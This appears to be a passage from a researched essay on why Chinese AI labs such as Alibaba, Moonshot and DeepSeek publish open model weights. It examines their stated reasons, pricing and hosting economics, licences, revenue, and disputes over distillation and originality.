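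The commercial side seems to have gained influence. According to *Alibaba shifts AI focus to paid models over open source Qwen*, AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, Alibaba put Zhou Jingren, a former senior executive at Alibaba Cloud, in charge of its AI division after disagreements over strategy and the departure of senior members of the Qwen team. The newspaper found that Alibaba was leaning towards models that customers pay to use. It already earned a lot by renting out chips and wanted a larger share of what customers spend on models. If so, Alibaba is less confident than Tsai suggested that computing sales alone can pay for free models. Still, its 2026 releases were mixed, as it published its first Max model in August and then kept the next one for paying customers.

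### The release of Qwen3.8

Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max on sale on 3 August 2026 and promised to publish the weights the following week. Outside China, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and described this as better value than foreign models of similar ability. It also said it would publish a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B.

Zhang wrote in the state-run newspaper Global Times that the purpose was to cut costs and remove barriers for developers and users, but this was the newspaper's wording, not Alibaba's. Zhang did attribute a claim about value to Alibaba, but it concerned the price of the API, which Alibaba could have set just as low without publishing the weights. When Alibaba reported its quarterly results on 20 August, it told investors that it had opened the weights but gave no reason in the passage about the model.

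The access argument is also much stronger for the 27-billion-parameter model than for the flagship. Most developers would have to rent a machine to run the flagship, and in the same month Alibaba Cloud launched a service on its own chips for running models of more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 饶. Publishing the flagship therefore fits the cloud argument better than the access argument. Publishing it still helps developers who can't afford the hardware, because other hosting companies can offer the model and compete on price, within the limits of Alibaba's licence.

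Zhang took the fuller justification from Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst who doesn't speak for Alibaba. Ma argued that a closed model is only a product, while an open one creates an ecosystem that gives a company a more lasting advantage than selling API access. He added that China's open approach would help ensure AI safety, but didn't explain how.

Alibaba's executives have said little about safety when arguing for openness. In his September 2025 speech, Wu predicted that AI would learn to improve itself and surpass human intelligence, and that models able to update their own parameters would run on every kind of device. He said Alibaba was optimistic about how people would live alongside such systems. He did not discuss the implications of publishing such a model's weights, or what people might do with today's models.

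Under the cloud argument, Alibaba can supervise the customers who bring it revenue, while people who run Qwen on their own machines pay it nothing.

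## Why does Moonshot say it publishes Kimi?

Moonshot's leaders have explained their releases less fully than Liang or Alibaba's executives have. The company's announcements mostly describe what each model can do and invite developers to try it. An engineer who worked on K2 gave the most detailed explanation on his personal blog, within days of the model's release in July 2025.

### The chatbot business before K2

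For its first two years, Moonshot put much of its effort into its chatbot. *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay on the online forum The Motte, quotes an early interview in which Yang Zhilin said he wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's approach to making money. Yang also doubted that a company could reach AGI if it cared too little about its users. Moonshot kept its main models closed but published some research models, such as Moonlight, which it used to test part of K2's training method.

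This worked for a while. By June 2024 Kimi was the most-used AI app in China, according to the essay, with about 22.8 million visits a month. But Moonshot was spending heavily on advertising. The essay puts the bill at around 200 million yuan a month in the autumn of 2024. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Chinese laboratories for Hugging Face, gave a much lower figure of tens of millions of yuan a year in Differentiated Understanding's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*. Whatever the amount, Wang said it bought little loyalty, because people tried Kimi, noticed nothing different about it and left. Moonshot was also bidding against ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot had more than 100 million monthly users by late 2024, according to KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China’s next “DeepSeek moment?”*

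Moonshot fell further behind after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to the essay, DeepSeek's daily users rose to 17 times Moonshot's. Moonshot stopped buying advertisements that spring, and Yang ended work on its K1 models to focus entirely on K2. So by the time Moonshot published a flagship model, it had already lost the lead that secrecy might have protected. Wang thinks many Chinese companies made the same calculation. He said that before R1, executives tended to publish weak models and keep good ones private, but afterwards they realised that a company outside the top rank might not get noticed unless it published.

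### What Moonshot and its engineer said about K2

In its official announcement, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI comes close to giving a reason when it writes that "advanced agentic intelligence is more open and accessible than ever". An agentic model carries out tasks by using software tools, as well as answering questions. Moonshot published two versions. K2-Instruct was ready for use in chat and as an agent. K2-Base, the model before the later stages of training, was for "researchers and builders who want full control" over fine-tuning.

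In the announcement, Moonshot does not say what those researchers and builders would achieve with control over K2-Base, or what anyone else might do with it. K2-Base had not been through the later stages of training, when developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The announcement's limitations section covers practical faults, such as K2 writing too much when a problem is hard.

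KrASIA reported that Justin Wong, an algorithm engineer at Moonshot, wrote the blog post. Its title means "After the release of Kimi K2: no longer just a ChatBot". At least two English versions exist, one in the Motte essay and one made with ChatGPT that Kellogg shared in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*. Both give the same three reasons for publishing the weights.

Wong's first reason was reputation. He thought K2 would have received far less attention as a closed service. He also thought it might have been criticised despite being good, as he felt had happened to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. In the Motte version, he estimates that a closed K2 would have got 5 percent as much attention as Grok 4. The other version of that sentence contains no number, so a translator may have added it.

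The second reason was help from outsiders. Within 24 hours of the release, other developers had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and made a compressed version. Wong said Moonshot's small team could not have done this work itself.

Wong considered the third reason more important. People who use a closed chatbot can't see what produces its answers. He had heard that some large companies ran dozens of models behind a single chat window, with hundreds of categories for sorting requests and elaborate rules for handling them. He accepted that this was a sensible and cheap way to please users, but he didn't think it led to AGI, and he expected a start-up that tried it to lose to a big company with product managers "polishing every button". Once the weights are public, outsiders have to be able to reproduce the paper's results with them, so the developer has to improve the model itself.

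The post is one engineer's view, and Wong may not have known exactly why Yang chose to publish K2. He said of Moonshot's advertising that he was only a programmer and the thinking behind it was above his level. Most of the reasons he gave for publishing are advantages for Moonshot. Outsiders could also benefit from the free development work and more honest test scores, but Wong did not argue that these benefits outweigh any harm.

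### Attention without advertising

The release of K2 did bring Moonshot attention. *Nature* covered the model in *'Another DeepSeek moment'* (Gibney, 2025), and downloads rose quickly on Hugging Face. By November 2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert thought Kimi was becoming a household name alongside DeepSeek and Qwen (quoted by Willison). He guessed that most people who loosely followed AI had known of no Chinese labs at the start of that year.

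It is less clear how much of this came from publishing the weights, because K2 was also good and cheap. KrASIA calculated that K2's API cost over 75 percent less than that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a popular model for programming. Some of Kimi's recovery also came before K2, as visits to its website rose 30 percent in June, the month before the release. Still, Wong's claim is plausible to the extent that a company whose chatbot was losing users would have had trouble getting foreign programmers to try a closed K2.

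The best test of the reputation argument came in March 2026, when Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor then had more than a million daily users, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Within hours, a developer discovered that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's K2.5. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison, saying it was proud that K2.5 had provided the foundation and describing Cursor's further training of the model as "the open model ecosystem we love to support".

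This was an impressive endorsement, since Cursor could have chosen any company's model. Tunguz thinks the age of the models mattered. He calculated that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, while the Chinese ones were seven weeks old. But Moonshot got the credit only because somebody checked which model Cursor had used. A company can build a product on open weights without telling its users whose model it is, so adoption doesn't always improve the developer's reputation. Moonshot tried to address this in K2's licence, which required very large products to display the model's name.

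Wong had written jokingly about a similar situation, saying he would harangue Moonshot's product team if an outsider built a better product on K2 than Moonshot's own. He was acknowledging a real disadvantage for Moonshot, because Cursor's product competes for the same programmers that Moonshot wants as customers.

Attention may not last, either. Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnect described Kimi's growing following on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but noted that users can usually switch models with one click in a menu. Moonshot therefore has to keep publishing strong models to stay visible, which is expensive. Wang thinks the money is well spent because a top score among open models is now the best advertisement a laboratory can have, so spending on training replaces spending on advertisements.

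Wang also cited recruitment, which Wong did not mention as a reason. Like Liang, he thinks openness attracts researchers, and he said some companies publish models partly as a perk for their staff. Wong's post supports this only indirectly. He wrote that he would leave if Moonshot stopped trying to build the most intelligent models, but he did not say the same about openness.

### What outsiders built

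Moonshot did get the help Wong described, and as quickly as he said. K2 took up almost a terabyte at release, far too much for an ordinary computer. On the day of the release, Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's machine-learning software MLX, reported that a compressed version ran at a usable speed on two high-end Mac desktops. The compression, called quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits, in this case four, which saves memory but can make a model slightly less accurate.

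Moonshot later switched to four-bit weights itself, training K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to work with them from the start. The download shrank to 594 gigabytes, and Hannun found that the model ran on the same pair of Macs with no loss of quality. Moonshot may have planned the change anyway, but outsiders had shown within a day of K2's release that people wanted a smaller version.

In March 2026, hobbyists ran K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on single Apple laptops by leaving most of the model on disk and loading only the experts needed for each token. One of them got about 1.7 tokens a second, or little more than one word per second. A developer might accept that speed for an experiment but not for daily work.

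Kimi is open, but its size makes it hard for most independent developers to use. When three Moonshot employees answered questions on Reddit in January 2026, two days after releasing K2.5, many of the first questions were requests for smaller models, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026). Users suggested 8, 32 or 70 billion parameters, and one employee replied, "Requests well received!" Asked about a model of around 100 billion parameters, the team suggested 200 or 300 billion instead, which would still be too large for most home computers. Alibaba serves these developers much better with its range of small Qwen models. Moonshot has far fewer people and has concentrated on its flagships, which suit hosting companies and firms like Cursor.

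Moonshot had itself benefited from DeepSeek's openness. Before training K2, its engineers tested several designs against that of DeepSeek-V3. None was clearly better, so they kept DeepSeek's design and made it wider. This let Moonshot concentrate on its training method instead of inventing a new design. It is a good example of the shared progress Liang said he wanted.

### Results that outsiders can reproduce

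Wong's third reason is the one that would benefit the public most, because honest published scores help anyone choosing a model. K2's announcement shows how far publishing the weights ensures honest scores.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, Moonshot reported that K2 working as an agent solved 65.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. The score rose to 71.6 percent when Moonshot generated several attempts and used "an internal scoring model" to pick the best. Moonshot released the weights of K2-Base and K2-Instruct but not the scoring model, so anyone with enough hardware can check the first figure but can't properly check the second.

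There was a similar gap on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. K2 scored 30 percent with Moonshot's in-house software for running the tasks and 25 percent with Terminus, which Moonshot also used for the DeepSeek and Qwen models in its comparison. Moonshot labelled all these scores clearly, and even K2's lower TerminalBench score beat both of those models. But the company still reported some scores that depended on more than the weights it published.

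Outside tests do not always use the published weights either. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K2 Thinking 93 percent on a simulated customer-service task, the highest score it had measured. When Willison quoted that result on the day of the release, Moonshot was the only company hosting the model, so the testers probably used Moonshot's own service. If so, they could not have ruled out the kind of hidden machinery that Wong objected to. Ruling it out would require repeating the test on the downloaded model.

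Another question in the January session came from a user who suspected that Moonshot had trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, because the model sometimes said it was Claude. The employees said this happened mainly when K2.5 had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives it before a conversation. They blamed their heavier use in training of recent programming text from the internet, which often mentions Claude. Anyone running the model can remove the system prompt and see what it calls itself, but they can't confirm the cause because Moonshot has not published its training data.

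Wong's argument also applies only to performance. If outsiders can reproduce a model's scores, its developer has to make the model capable, but the developer faces no similar pressure to make it safe unless outsiders also test for safety and customers care about the results.

### Later statements

Moonshot added little to these reasons over the following year. Yang and his team took questions on Reddit in November 2025, after releasing K2 Thinking. The highlights in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap* cover the model's speed, its writing style, the hardest part of training it and plans for the next model, but not why the company publishes its weights. The session took place on a forum for people who run models on their own hardware, so most of the audience probably already supported open weights.

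Yang's talk at a Beijing conference in January 2026 was also mostly technical. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he quoted a conversation with Kimi about why people should keep developing AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This does acknowledge that people are afraid of AGI, but it is a reason to build AGI, and a company could accept it while keeping its weights private. It also doesn't address which fears are justified or whether publishing the weights makes any of them worse.

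When Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, it again talked about capability. Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that more parameters mean "a higher ceiling" for what a model can do.

### The K3 shortage

Outside commentators saw Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity as a new reason for it to publish K3. Three days after the launch, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argued that open weights help a company in this position because other firms can run the model on chips they have already bought, including for users its developer couldn't have served. He said this makes publishing more attractive to Chinese laboratories,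 because American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022, though he did not think the controls fully explained why they publish.

This is Chan's inference. Moonshot did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, but its employees have talked about the shortage of computing power. In the November 2025 session they said Moonshot had once built a model that could take in a million tokens at a time but was too expensive to serve. In January 2026 one of them said the gap in computing power with American laboratories was not closing. They did not link either problem to the decision to publish.

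The timing of the K3 release only partly fits Chan's explanation. Moonshot promised at the launch to publish the weights by 27 July, so it made the decision before the rush of subscribers. It may have expected a shortage, since users had complained about slow and unstable service when K2 came out. But if extra capacity had been the main purpose, Moonshot could have published the weights on the first day. Instead it was the only seller for about a week and a half, and ran short of capacity in that time.

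K2 is a clearer example of outside hosts doing what Moonshot could not. In August 2025 Moonshot launched a faster version of its K2 service that it said raised the speed from 10 to 40 tokens a second. A month later, Willison tried an updated K2 on Groq, an American company with its own specialised chips, and got 445 tokens a second. Cursor also relied on an outside host, the American company Fireworks, to train and run its version of K2.5, under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership.

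Moonshot also loses some control over who uses its models when other companies host them. While Moonshot was the only company offering K3, it could turn customers away, as it did when it ran out of capacity, and it could have turned away someone using K3 for fraud. Once several companies offer the model, that person can try another host, and each host decides what to screen for.

Other hosts added capacity for K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights, though the licence terms for large hosting businesses may have kept some of them away at first. Most hosts initially charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That was five to seven times K2's launch price, and the same as Anthropic had charged for Claude Sonnet 4 when K2 was undercutting it.

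## How can a company earn money from a model it gives away?

A developer that publishes its weights can still charge for running the model, because many customers would rather pay per token than manage a server. But anyone else with enough hardware can sell access to the same model. Liang says DeepSeek keeps its costs and prices so low that nobody can profitably undercut it. Alibaba also hopes to rent out computers, and Moonshot's licence lets it seek payment from large hosting companies.

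### The price war of 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek offered V2 for 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. Zhipu cut a price five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. In a July interview with 暗涌, a 36Kr offshoot, Liang said the reaction had surprised him. He said Zhipu had only made an entry-level model cheaper, and that ByteDance was the first to bring a flagship down to DeepSeek's price.

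Liang said DeepSeek set its prices slightly above its costs, on the principle that it should neither sell at a loss nor make exorbitant profits. He said research into new model designs had lowered those costs, and he thought everyone should be able to afford AI. He believed the big companies had much higher costs and were losing money to match DeepSeek's prices, as Chinese internet firms used to do to win users.

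If he was right, V2 was cheap because of good engineering, while its rivals relied on subsidies. Either way, the price war didn't depend on open weights, because ByteDance matched DeepSeek's price with closed models.

### Ten months to pay for the hardware

In the leaked transcript of the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang describes a reasonable profit as recovering the cost of a batch of new hardware in about ten months. He says DeepSeek sets its API prices to achieve this, and he equates it with a sixfold profit.

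The sixfold figure follows if the hardware lasts five years. A server that earns back its purchase price in ten months will, at that rate, bring in six times that price over 60 months. After subtracting the purchase price, the surplus is five times the cost of the hardware.

The result depends heavily on how long the server stays useful. Liang mentions writing servers off over three or five years, and three years gives only 3.6C. The result also depends on demand and prices staying steady. The table shows total receipts as a multiple of the purchase price under different assumptions.

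| Hardware life | Steady receipts | Half the expected use | Receipts halve each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 36 months | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Liang doesn't say whether the ten-month estimate includes the cost of electricity, buildings and the staff who run the servers. If not, those costs must be subtracted from every figure in the table. The rule also leaves out research and training, which cost the same however many servers the company uses to sell tokens. A company with few customers could recover the price of each server in ten months and still lose money overall. Liang estimated that DeepSeek would need about $1 billion in annual revenue to cover all its expenses, including research.

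During the meeting, someone typed a comment that a ten-month payback was too profitable. Liang agreed that DeepSeek could cut prices further, but said this would attract little extra use because everyone could already afford the current prices. He said that, for the same reason, doubling the price would nearly double revenue, and he presented DeepSeek's decision not to do so as an example of its restraint.

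### The 545 percent margin

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published figures on GitHub for 24 hours of V3 and R1 traffic. Its servers took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. Of the input tokens, 342 billion were cached, meaning the system had already processed the same text and could reuse the work. R1's prices per million tokens were 14 cents for cached input, 55 cents for other input and $2.19 for output. At those prices, the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027.

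DeepSeek put the cost of the servers at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. The difference between the revenue and this cost is 545 percent of the cost, or about 85 percent of the revenue.

DeepSeek's revenue of $562,027 a day was theoretical. The company had priced every token at R1's rates, although V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* included the company's warning that its real revenue was much lower. ChinaTalk's analysis of the transcript missed this and presented the figure as what R1's API earned on an average day.

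Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, treats the 545 percent margin as support for Liang's sixfold rule. The numbers are similar, but the margin compares a day's hypothetical sales with a day's rent, while the rule compares five years of receipts with a purchase price. DeepSeek was using about 1,814 chips on average, so the theoretical revenue was roughly $9,300 per chip per month. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, it would have paid for itself in little more than four months. The 2025 figures show that DeepSeek could run its models for far less than it charged paying customers, but they can't confirm the ten-month rule.

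### DeepSeek raises its prices

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April 2026 at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. It soon offered a 75 percent discount and made it permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026). Two days earlier, Liang had told the investors that staff cheered in the company chat when a model's price fell to a quarter of what it had been, probably referring to this cut.

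The cut set off another price war, but the low price didn't last. By the end of June DeepSeek was planning to charge $1.77 per million output tokens at busy times, twice the discounted rate, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4系列正式商用，峰谷分级定价今日生效、高峰时段价格翻倍* (钟, 2026) reported a much larger increase in August, when V4-Pro's output price rose from 6 yuan to 13.5 yuan at quiet times and 27 yuan (about $4) during Chinese working hours.

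DeepSeek (2026) said the lower off-peak rates would let customers schedule their work more flexibly. That explains why the off-peak rate was lower than the peak rate, but not why even the off-peak rate was more than double the old price. The most likely reason is a shortage of chips, since higher prices discourage some use and raise money for more hardware.

The increase is hard to reconcile with the ten-month rule. If the May price recovered the cost of a server in ten months, twice the revenue would recover it in five. Either DeepSeek had begun to take more than Liang's reasonable profit, or hardware had become much more expensive, or the May price had never recovered the cost that quickly.

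### Can other hosts charge less?

Liang told the investors that a ten-month payback left no profit for outside hosts. He said that if DeepSeek instead tried to make a hundredfold profit, a host with costs 20 times as high could still undercut it.

Early prices supported him. When R1 came out, the American hosts Together and Fireworks charged $7 and $8 respectively per million tokens, whether input or output, while DeepSeek charged 55 cents for input and $2.19 for output.

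By the autumn of 2026, some hosts charged less than DeepSeek. The table lists prices per million tokens, with the input price first. DeepSeek's August prices are converted from yuan.

| Model | Developer's price | Outside host's price | Date of host's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, August version | about $0.66 / $1.98 off-peak, double at peak | Ionstream: $0.149 / $1.48 | 3 October |
| V4-Pro, April version | $0.435 / $0.87 before the August increase | Baidu: $0.171 / $0.341 | 11 October |
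| V4.1-Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 off-peak, double at peak | OpenRouter listing: $0.036 / $0.50 | 20 November |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | most early hosts: $3 / $15 | 27 July |

The table includes V4-Pro because DeepSeek still sells it. The company dropped its September plan to phase out the model before the plan took effect, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026).

The host with the lowest advertised input price can still cost more overall. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared 22 providers and found Relace cheapest for input, at 11 cents, but Relace charged $2.70 for output. The total also depends on the price of cached input, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists at 2.2 cents per million tokens off-peak, while Ionstream charged 8.8 cents.

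If a job with a million input tokens had the same mix of cached input, uncached input and output as DeepSeek's 2025 traffic, it would cost about 52 cents at Ionstream, about 85 cents at Relace or at DeepSeek off-peak, and $1.70 at DeepSeek's peak rate. But a programming agent may send the same long files to a model repeatedly. If 95 percent of its input were cached and it wrote only 20,000 tokens, the job would cost about 12 cents at Ionstream and 9 cents at DeepSeek off-peak. DeepSeek can therefore still be cheaper for some heavy users if they can avoid Chinese working hours.

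Baidu's price for the April version is stronger evidence against Liang, because it is less than half what DeepSeek charged after the cut that made its staff cheer. However, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) recorded that Baidu's service passed only three of five "smoke" tests, which are quick checks that software works. Baidu may also be selling at a loss to attract cloud customers. Liang's claim was about what hosts could do profitably, which can't be judged from their prices without knowing their costs.

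Host prices also change from day to day. The output price of V4-Pro's August version more than doubled overnight, from $4.44 to $9.50, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026). Hosts set most of these prices, although the headline names DeepSeek. For example, overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) describes a December price change for a model that DeepSeek had stopped selling in September. The same report listed the April version of V4-Pro at $0.89 for input and $1.51 for output, more than DeepSeek had charged in the summer.

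Customers who liked the older V4-Flash can still buy it. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at 18 cents per million output tokens, roughly a quarter of DeepSeek's last off-peak price. Customers have this option because DeepSeek published the weights. It could reverse its price cut but not the release.

Moonshot has kept more control over K3. Willison explains that a company selling access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot has discussed taking 30 percent of revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report cited in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). On those terms, a host charging Moonshot's price would keep $10.50 of every $15, so its running costs would have to be at least 30 percent below that price for it to break even.

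The licence may partly explain why most early hosts matched Moonshot's price. But they were also selling a new model that Moonshot couldn't supply fast enough, so they had little reason to discount it. This kind of agreement could also require hosts to screen for misuse. DeepSeek can't impose such terms, because the MIT licence lets hosts sell its models without asking or paying.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max at $2 and $6, well below Moonshot's prices for K3. According to Zhang, it charged slightly less in China, at 12 and 36 yuan. Alibaba has less to lose than DeepSeek if another company sells Qwen more cheaply, because that company may rent computers from Alibaba Cloud.

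### What the companies earn

Moonshot is the clearest example of a company that publishes its best model and still sells access to it. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly the latest month's recurring income multiplied by twelve, passed $300 million in mid-June 2026. More than 70 percent of its revenue came from its API, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. 杨, citing Bloomberg, reported that annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, after K3's release, and that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

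Moonshot gave investors both figures while raising money, and neither is a year's actual income. A rate of $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month. Still, the growth suggests that publishing K3's weights in late July didn't destroy demand for Moonshot's own service. Openness may not have caused the growth, since K3 was also among the best models on the market.

The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says DeepSeek could earn "a few hundred million US dollars" from business customers in 2026. He also says it might soon make a net profit, or might already be making one. But a few hundred million dollars is well short of the $1 billion he thought would cover all its costs.

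Alibaba's 17.9 billion yuan of AI product revenue in the September quarter was much larger, but that figure doesn't show how much came from open Qwen models.

Companies that host other developers' models also earn a lot. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), the investor Cynthia Zhang said that Fireworks, which runs Cursor's version of Kimi K2.5, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, and described its business as deploying Chinese open models for large companies. If her figure is right, a single American host was earning about as much as Moonshot without paying to train the models.

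### Who pays for the research?

Critics argue that these prices are low only because somebody else is covering the losses. In June, Moonshot sought $2 billion from investors in its third funding round in six months, Dina (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*. In September, 钛媒体 asked in *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* why a company with so much revenue was still chasing investors. DeepSeek also raised outside money in 2026, though Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, or two-fifths of the total, according to Beliūnas.

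Zhipu, which also publishes models, has disclosed more about its finances. It had 724 million yuan in revenue in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion, according to 环球网. It spent 3.18 billion yuan on research, more than four times its revenue. An analyst quoted in the article warned that such companies could run out of cash if investors stopped funding them before their sales caught up with their costs.

Running a model costs much less than developing one, so a low price per token can cover the cost of producing that token. DeepSeek's 2025 figures support this, as do the prices charged by small companies that host its models, which have no obvious reason to subsidise the people who use them. But these hosts can charge so little partly because they don't have to recover training costs, and the more business they win, the less revenue the developer has for research.

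Liang told the investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could concentrate on selling API access and earn enough to support a listed company. This is plausible because DeepSeek could then spend far less on research, but it doesn't show that API sales can pay for increasingly expensive models while progress continues. Liang also expected competition to reduce the number of serious Chinese developers to three or four, so each could spread its costs over more customers.

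Critics also say that Chinese developers save money by distilling American models. Some of the savings come from the less controversial practice of reusing published designs, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's V3. Sharing designs lowers the total cost of research, but the company that does the original work still has to pay for it. Closed developers also rely on investors, so outside funding doesn't make open release unsustainable. But it makes today's prices poor evidence of what open models will cost once their developers have to pay for research out of sales.

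## What part does national standing play in the case for openness?

Some arguments for open models are about China rather than any one company. In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said China should stop following others and contribute original technology to the world. In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek wanted to help China build its own chips and the software for them. Chinese state media also say that open models bring AI to poorer countries. The companies make this point less often and in less political terms.

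### From follower to contributor

Liang thought that China had taken almost no part in real innovation during three decades of computing, and that Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software from abroad and then made money from applications. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says China should "gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding" as its economy develops.

People often said that Chinese AI was a year or two behind American AI. Liang replied that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that a country that only imitated would always be behind. He thought the problem was that Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people for research, not that they lacked money.

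Liang also had a practical reason to care about original research. He estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. That made four times as much in total, while the United States was restricting their supply of chips. Most of these developers were copying the design of Meta's Llama, which he considered two generations out of date.

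This argument supports publishing research better than it supports publishing weights. A company can be original in secret, but to contribute in Liang's sense it has to tell others what it has found, and a paper is enough for that. Releasing the weights also lets outsiders run the model and see that the design works. That proof matters to engineers who feel that foreigners don't respect them. In an essay that ChinaTalk published soon after R1 came out, the newsletter writer Kevin Xu wrote that many Chinese programmers know the West suspects them of stealing or cheating, and that they want to make something good enough for foreign firms to take for free. Xu called this "some nationalism, some engineering pride".

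Moonshot's Yang Zhilin made a similar point about reputation when he told People's Daily that developers around the world are starting to use Chinese open models as benchmarks and that foreign institutions study them.

### The distillation dispute

American officials think China's progress owes a lot to copying. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported.

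A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a developer keep the answer to an expensive query and reuse it for training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for its investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

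In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.

Another case shows why it can be hard to tell who distilled which model. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. They didn't need Alibaba's involvement because the Qwen model's weights were public. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Liang had said something similar about imitation a few months earlier.

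Distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors. In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

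The same dispute affects how much credit Chinese developers deserve for catching up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither side offered a measurement. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it can't reproduce everything a leading model does and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

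The companies have said little that would settle the question. AsiaOne reported that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment. In January, Moonshot employees gave an innocent explanation for why K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, but nobody outside the company can check it. Liang's remark that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data suggests that the company produces many of its own training examples. But in the translation published by The Lowdown, he also says that good labelling is too expensive for DeepSeek, whether it hires others or does the work itself. That would give DeepSeek a strong reason to use answers from someone else's model.

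### What the companies invented

The companies' new model designs are harder to explain by distillation, because a model's answers show what it can do but not how its network is arranged. The leading American companies also keep the designs of their best models secret.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is a good example. As a language model writes, it keeps a set of numbers for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. On long texts, these numbers take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version instead, which is why V2 needed so much less memory. Liang said the idea came to a researcher who had been studying how earlier designs evolved, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

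Moonshot changed the same part of the model in K3. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The summary loses some detail, so K3 combines linear attention with the ordinary kind. According to Moonshot's own figure, reported by Xinhua, its design and training improvements raised computing efficiency by 250 percent.

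State media sometimes overstate Chinese developers' achievements. People's Daily credits DeepSeek's early 2025 models with innovations in mixture-of-experts designs that researchers elsewhere then adopted. But DeepSeek had introduced its version by May 2024, in V2, and other developers had used the general idea for years.

So Liang's claim to originality is well supported for model design but much less certain for training data, because the data is unpublished and outsiders can't search it for answers copied from American models.

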